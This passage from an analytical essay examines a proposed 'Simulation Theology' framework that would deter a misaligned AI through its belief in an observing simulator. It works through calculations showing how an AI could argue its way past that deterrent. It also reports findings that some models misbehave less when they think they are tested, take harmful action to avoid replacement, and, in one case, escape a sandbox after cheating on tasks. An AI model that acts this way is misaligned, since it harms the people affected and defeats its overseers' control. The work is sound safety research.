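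An AI might instead change its goals to protect itself from judges. Miller and colleagues consider a stranger who threatens to destroy paperclips throughout an infinite universe. A paperclip maximiser would obey the stranger even if it gave the threat a probability of only 10⁻¹², but it could rewrite its goals so that giving in was no longer the best choice. An AI that had done this to escape Pascal's mugging might also ignore simulators who made similarly improbable threats in order to protect people.

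### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching an AI a complete account of its simulators and what they want, which he calls Simulation Theology. He bases it on robot training, in which thousands of simulated robots gain experience that improves a single shared controller, which engineers then install in a real robot. In Simulation Theology, our universe is a simulation of this kind, and human beings are the trainees whose lives improve a shared network that the simulator will one day use in its own world.

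Habdank's proposal is meant to give the AI a purpose, a stake and an observer. The purpose is a flourishing humanity, which the simulation exists to produce. The stake is the AI's survival, because the simulator would end a simulation that stopped producing useful lives, and the AI would end with it. The observer sees everything the AI does. Habdank thinks each makes up for a weakness in the others. A model that only believes it is watched behaves well only while that belief lasts, and a model that has a stake but no observer may gamble that nobody will notice a single offence.

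Habdank bases the AI's duties on what would spoil the training. In the method he has in mind, the controller learns only from its own actions. A person whom the AI coerces or manipulates is carrying out the AI's choices, so the network learns nothing useful about human choices from that person's life. Identical lives would add little, however pleasant they were. The AI therefore must not kill people, control them or make them all alike. Habdank also denies that anyone inside the simulation can know the simulator's aims in detail, so neither the AI nor a person trying to manipulate it can claim to act on the simulator's behalf.

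The deterrent works if

pqL > G

Here p is the AI's credence in Simulation Theology, q is the chance that a harmful plan leads the simulator to intervene or end the simulation, L is the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G is what the AI would gain from the plan. If p is 0.002, q is 0.5 and L is 10,000, the expected loss pqL is 10 units, and the AI gives up any plan for which G is less than 10.

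Habdank argues that the AI can't estimate q, because it can't see how much harm the simulator tolerates, and that it should therefore do no harm at all. But not knowing q is no reason to think it is high. He accepts that, on his account, human history has included a great deal of harm without ending the simulation. An AI could take this as evidence that the simulator tolerates a lot of harm. If it lowered its estimate of q to 0.1, the expected loss would be 2 units, and it would go ahead with a plan worth 5 units.

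### Whether the AI would accept the purpose

The argument in Simulation Theology depends on the purpose of the simulation. Habdank notes that Hanson, who also started from the suspicion that we may be simulated, advised people to care less about others. Habdank therefore gives the simulation a purpose that favors humanity, training human minds, and says openly that he chose it because it would make an AI safer. The credence p covers both the existence of a simulator and this purpose. If an AI has a credence of 0.2 that it is simulated and thinks that one simulation in a hundred trains human minds, its p is 0.002.

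Habdank expects a training simulation because engineers already use simulations to train minds for work outside them. But those minds are artificial, like the ones that control robots, and developers also test AI systems in artificial environments. An AI could reasonably conclude that it was the trainee and that the people around it were part of the exercise. Casper's suggestion that developers should tell an AI about its simulated precursors would encourage this conclusion.

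Habdank answers that people inside the simulation built the AI, so it isn't one of the agents the simulation trains. He adds that the simulator would have no reason to build a separate system to carry the AI out into the real world. This is consistent, but it assumes that the trainees are human. If the simulation trains AIs, the human history that led to this one may be only background, and the simulator may plan to take this AI out. Its trainer might want obedience, patience or ambition, and the AI would have no way to tell which.

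Rival hypotheses about the simulator's purpose can weaken the deterrent even if the AI thinks Habdank's is the most likely. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.002 to Simulation Theology and 0.0015 to a simulator that would end the simulation if the AI gave up the plan. With q at 0.5 and L at 10,000 for both, the net expected loss from going ahead is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 units. The plan is worth 5 units, so the AI would carry it out, although Simulation Theology alone would have deterred it.

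An AI might also accept the purpose and decide that suffering is useful training, because Simulation Theology includes resilience under adversity among the qualities that human lives should develop. Habdank recognises this danger and answers that the AI could plainly see the harm but could not know its value to the simulator. This is a sensible rule, but it works by having the AI set aside its guesses about the simulator and follow ordinary ethics.

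Habdank's insistence on honesty creates another difficulty. He thinks it would be wrong to present the worldview as fact, and wants designers to tell the AI that they constructed it and that nobody can currently confirm or rule out its main premise. He is right, since an AI that discovered a deception might reject the whole account. But an AI that knows its designers chose a purpose to protect themselves learns nothing about its simulator from that choice. Habdank replies that the deterrent doesn't need certainty, only a large enough product of p, q and L. With a small p, however, L has to be very large, and the AI would again be letting an improbable judge decide what it does.

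### The tests Habdank proposes

Habdank has not tested Simulation Theology. He proposes training eight versions of the same model on different material, with equal amounts of data and computing power. He would then compare them with one another and with the original model, without this training. One version would learn all of Simulation Theology. The table shows what the other seven would learn and what it would mean if one of them did as well as the first.

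| What the model learns | What equal performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | The training has no benefit |
| Ordinary safety training | Any additional safety training would do |
| An all-seeing observer, without consequences | Belief in being watched is enough |
| A threat of shutdown or punishment, without an all-seeing observer | Deterrence is enough |
| Its survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | The stake is enough |
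| Human flourishing matters, stated plainly | The purpose is enough |
| An equally elaborate cosmology with no bearing on its conduct | An elaborate story is enough |
| The same conduct stated as rules | The worldview adds nothing to the rules |

The main measurements are how often the model acts covertly, whether it accepts being shut down, and how much its behavior differs between matched situations where it does and doesn't seem to be observed. The experiment could start without any training, by putting each version's material into the instructions an existing model reads before a conversation. Later stages would involve training models on the material and looking for signs of the worldview in their internal workings.

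This design carefully tests whether the worldview improves behavior, and particularly whether plain rules would work as well. It is less suited to the problem of rival purposes, because no version is taught about a simulator that wants something else, such as entertainment. Habdank comes closer by proposing to expose the trained models to arguments that turn the worldview towards harm and to alternative accounts of what they are. A version taught that the simulator has a rival purpose would show more directly whether the model's behavior changes because it believes in a simulator or because of what it believes the simulator wants.

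### Evidence from language models

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues published stress tests of 16 language models in invented situations where a model could, for example, take harmful action to avoid being replaced. They told Anthropic's model Claude to assess whether it was in a test before it acted. According to Habdank, Claude misbehaved less often when it called the situation a test than when it mistakenly called it real.

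This result alone doesn't show that the judgment caused the better behavior. A scenario that looked more artificial might have made Claude both more suspicious and less inclined to misbehave. Habdank also cites experiments on training models not to scheme, which support a causal link. In those experiments, awareness of being evaluated reduced models' covert actions, and lack of that awareness increased them.

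These findings support one assumption of anthropic capture, that an AI may behave better if it thinks somebody is judging it. But the likely judges were the models' developers, whose views the models had learned well in training. Unlike a model that suspects such a test, an AI facing an unknown simulator would have to work out whether its judge approves of blackmail before deciding whether to avoid it.

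Expecting a judgment doesn't always lead to good behavior either. In 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Habdank reports that attempts to cheat on their tasks were a primary cause, and that an independent investigation found that the agents had realized this was unethical. An AI that believed in a simulator might similarly try to get the reward without doing what the simulator wanted.

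Trials posted on LessWrong in 2026 tested selected language models on questions about a larger kind of judge, Bostrom's cosmic host. They also tested whether giving the models different constitutions (written statements of principles) would change their attitudes. In early results, each family of models tended to give its own characteristic answers, and the models kept returning to human interests even when a constitution encouraged a wider view.

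This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a model will abandon people to please distant civilisations. But the models only answered questions about the cosmic host. They didn't have to give anything up because of it or choose an act that an unseen judge might punish. Their attachment to human interests may come from having learned from human writing. Someone also wrote them a constitution that specified which values to consider, whereas an agent facing an unknown judge lacks that information.

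An experiment on unknown values would give a model the same choice several times, each time telling it that a powerful observer would reward or punish it. The observer would want kindness in one condition and drama in another, and in a third the model wouldn't be told what the observer wanted. If the model behaved in the third condition as it does when it suspects its developers are testing it, it would probably be assuming that the observer shared its developers' values. If it behaved as it does with no observer, it would be treating the possible rewards and punishments as cancelling out.
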